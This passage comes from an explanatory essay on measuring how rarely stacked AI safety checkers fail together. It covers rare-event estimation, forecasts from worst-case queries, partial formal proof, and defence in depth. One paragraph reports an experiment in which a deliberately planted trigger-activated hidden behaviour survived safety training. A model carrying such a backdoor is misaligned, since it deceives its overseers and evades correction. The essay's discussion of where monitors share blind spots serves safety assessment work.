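where $p$ is the original distribution. Suppose a failure needs three particular tokens, each with a probability of one in 1,000, so that its true probability is $10^{-9}$. If the tester raises each token's probability to one half, one input in eight causes a failure. Each of these counts with a weight of $(0.001/0.5)^3=8\times10^{-9}$, so the average is again $10^{-9}$. A few hundred runs are then enough for a good estimate, but the tester must first find out which tokens matter. Wu and Hilton's methods search for them with gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the model's output.

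Another method, *quadratic logit decomposition*, doesn't need an example of the failure. It records the model's activations, the numbers from which the model computes its answer, and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. This treats the two parts as independent, although uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. The method relies on the same kind of assumption as the product rule, applied inside one model.

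Importance sampling gave the best results in Wu and Hilton's comparison. But they scored all the methods after an adjustment fitted using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application. Parulekar and Liu (2026) objected to this adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and repeated the comparison without it on the same small models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no failure and returned an estimate of zero. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest events.

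Parulekar and Liu propose a method that approaches the failure in stages. It measures how close each set of activations comes to producing the target token, keeps the closest sets, generates new ones near them and repeats the process. If one in ten sets reaches each new stage, multiplying the fractions over nine stages gives an estimate of $10^{-9}$. This doesn't assume independence, because each fraction is the probability of reaching a stage given that the previous one was reached.

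However, the new activations come from a fitted distribution, and errors in the fit caused some severe underestimates. The staged estimates were less biased overall but varied more in accuracy from token to token. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety assessor might, the older method scored better because it tended to overestimate.

None of these experiments estimates joint failure. Wu and Hilton's definition of the problem would allow such an estimate, since a tester could treat the three checkers as one model and define failure as a miss by all three. But the gradient searches and the activation methods require access to the models' internals, so three competing suppliers would have to open their models to the same tester. The test would also have to use realistic requests instead of random tokens, and count missed dangers instead of occurrences of one chosen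 token.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues forecast what a model will do on many queries from its behaviour on a few. They use the fact that language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Testers can measure it by running the query many times, or calculate it from the model's word probabilities if the behaviour is one specific answer.

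The forecast depends on the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Under assumptions from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, it follows

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the ten highest values in the test.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries finds that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-4}$ and one in 1,000 above $10^{-2}$. The exponent halves each time $n$ grows tenfold, so the formula predicts that one query in 10,000 will exceed $10^{-1}$ and one in 100,000 will exceed about 0.32. A model that almost never gave dangerous instructions in the test would have a roughly one-in-three chance of giving them on the worst of 100,000 queries.

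In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability were more accurate, off by a factor of about six or seven. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to the values for all the queries instead of only the highest ones, had larger errors in both tasks.

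These tests extrapolated at most about a thousandfold beyond the data. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries too, but going from 1,000 queries to three billion would be a three millionfold extrapolation. A dangerous kind of query that occurs once in ten million would probably not appear in the test, so it would not affect the fitted curve. Butler and Finelli's extrapolation from debugging data had the same problem.

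The method forecasts the behaviour of single models, but elicitation probabilities could also help measure joint failure. If three models run separately and make their own random choices, their misses on any *fixed* request $x$ are independent, as are those of the programs in Eckhardt and Lee's model. All three miss the request with probability $m_1(x)\,m_2(x)\,m_3(x)$, where $m_i(x)$ is model $i$'s probability of missing it. Averaging this product over a random sample of requests estimates the joint miss rate without assuming independence across requests.

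In the example with 1% hard requests, a sample of 10,000 dangerous requests contains about a hundred hard ones. If testers run each request 1,000 times through each model, they find miss probabilities near 0.1 on the hard requests and near zero on the others. The product of the three models' miss probabilities, averaged over all the requests, is about $10^{-5}$. A single run of the same requests would have a 90% chance of showing no triple miss. Testers need only 10,000 labels for the repeated runs, because one label covers all the runs of a request.

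This is easier than measuring the difficulty function for ordinary software, which requires many separately written programs. But repeated runs can't reveal kinds of request that aren't in the sample. With 10,000 distinct requests, up to about three in 10,000 could belong to an unseen kind that every model always misses, so the upper limit on the joint miss rate is still $3\times10^{-4}$. Repetition also adds no information if the models always give the same verdict on the same request.

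Searching for dangerous answers could reduce the number of test runs needed. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that pushes a model towards unsafe answers to a fixed query and then reweights the results, as in importance sampling.

### Proving part of a program and sampling the rest

For ordinary programs, testers can sample less by proving that most inputs are safe. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, do this with a tool called DiSE, which divides the possible inputs into regions according to the program's branches. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, tries to prove that the tested program behaves the same way throughout a region. If it can't, DiSE draws random inputs from that region alone. The reported margin of error is the sampling uncertainty plus the total probability of any regions neither proved nor sampled.

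In one example, a safety monitor always returns the right answer for inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of use. One call to the solver verifies all of these inputs, so the tool runs its remaining tests on the other 0.57%. Each of those tests is about 176 times as informative as a test on a random input.

If $w$ is the probability of the unproved region and $\tau$ is the target, the tester needs about

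$$n\approx\frac{3w}{\tau}$$

tests in that region without a failure. With a target of $10^{-9}$, proving all but a thousandth of the inputs safe cuts the number from three billion to three million. Proving all but a millionth cuts it to 3,000. These savings come from a calculation, while Ray and Thakkar's experiments used much less demanding targets.

DiSE found the exact failure rate for 59 of 126 programs from a software-verification competition, while a method that used only proofs found it for 51. DiSE's typical margin of error was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for proofs alone and 0.05 for sampling alone. Sampling did better on the typical program because many of the failure rates were close to zero. DiSE had a clear advantage where failures were rare and confined to a small region. In one such case, it reached a decision after about 520 runs, while ordinary sampling had not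 reached one after 200,000.

Ray and Thakkar tested one program at a time. The programs were small, deterministic and limited to whole-number arithmetic, and Ray and Thakkar assumed that the input distribution was known exactly. Their approach could in principle bound the joint failure rate of several small programs by combining them into one program that counts as failing only when all of them give a wrong answer.

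Formal verification is much harder to apply to three language models. A solver would have to prove that, for every dangerous request in some region of the input space, at least one of the models catches it, and nobody has a formal definition of "dangerous".

### The case for layers and the warnings about them

Developers call the use of several safeguards *defence in depth*. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plan for preventing misuse and that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. The paper also cites the researcher Neel Nanda, who treats interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as one of several layers of protection. None of these positions requires the layers to fail independently, because a developer who thinks every safeguard has gaps can reasonably add another even if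 some of the gaps overlap.

The degree of overlap matters when a developer puts a number on the combined protection, for instance in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer can state in such an argument that it uses three models, but needs separate evidence to claim that only one request in a billion gets past all three.

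Dung and Mai support defence in depth, which combines several AI safety techniques, because they doubt that any single technique is reliable enough. But they worry that the techniques share failure modes, the conditions under which a technique may stop working. They compared seven techniques, including training on human feedback and having models debate each other, against seven possible failure modes. One of these is a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which could defeat several techniques designed for weaker systems. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes but still differ noticeably.

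Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, so it gives no failure correlation. They cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove a hidden behaviour activated by a particular trigger in the prompt. The training combined human feedback, examples of good answers and adversarial training. The experiment shows that several layers can fail together, but the researchers had planted the behaviour deliberately, so it doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

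Dung and Mai recommend valuing a safeguard that fails under different conditions from existing ones, even if it fails more often. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 1% of the time. Adding one that also fails 1% of the time, but shares half of those failures, leaves a joint failure rate of 0.5%. Adding one that fails 10% of the time, independently of the first, leaves 0.1%, so a developer who compares only the individual failure rates would choose the less effective addition.

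*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) raises a similar concern about software development, where AI models increasingly write code, defend it and test it for weaknesses. Standards for independent verification address whether the checking organisation is separate from the developer, but Ghanem argues that two separate organisations can still use the same model or models trained on the same public code. Changing the supplier changes the training procedure and perhaps the underlying model, but the old and new models usually share much of their training data.

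As evidence, Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same kinds of mistake. But Ghanem says nobody has yet measured whether models in all three roles fail together, and treats the idea that they do as a hypothesis to test.

The proposed test compares how often a checker misses flaws in two groups:

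$$\rho=\frac{\text{miss rate on the builder's own flaws}}{\text{miss rate on flaws planted independently}}.$$

If a checker misses 20% of the builder's flaws and 5% of the planted ones, $\rho$ is 4, meaning that its failures coincide with the builder's four times as often as they would if the two models failed independently. The comparison is fair only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the builder's. If they are easier to find, $\rho$ will be high even when the two models share no particular weakness.

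Ghanem doesn't reject automated checking. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities. Ghanem also expects formal proofs and conventional analysis tools to restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. The concern remains for faults that only another language model could catch.

### Who multiplies the probabilities

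Dung and Mai multiply failure probabilities only as an illustration. Ten safeguards that each fail with a probability of 0.1 would all fail together with a probability of $10^{-10}$ if they were independent, and 0.1 if they always failed together. They quote no combined probability from Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so their account shows that the companies rely on layers of safeguards, but not that the companies multiply failure probabilities.

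Tunctürk and colleagues used the product rule in an actual assessment, but varied the degree of independence they assumed. With full independence, they estimated the failure probability of their three-model vote at between 3.6% and 6.2%. They then assumed that a fraction $\gamma$ of the best model's failures came from a cause common to all three. Raising $\gamma$ from zero to one increased the upper estimate only to 7.2%.

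Dependence may still matter despite that small change, because the calculation treats shared failures as a fraction of the best model's failures, and the best model, GPT-5-mini, never failed in the test. Even with $\gamma$ set to one, the calculation therefore allows for very little overlap between the failures of the other two models, Gemini and Qwen. On the harder substances, those two could have failed together in as many as 10% of the runs, compared with about 4% under independence, and the shared fraction can't represent most of that difference.

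The same formula is much more sensitive to common causes when the models are equally reliable, as in the company's claim about dangerous requests. The joint miss rate is at least $\gamma\times10^{-3}$, where $\gamma$ is the fraction of each model's misses that have a cause common to all three. If that fraction is one in a hundred, the joint rate is at least $10^{-5}$. To claim $10^{-9}$, the company would have to show that the fraction is less than one in a million.
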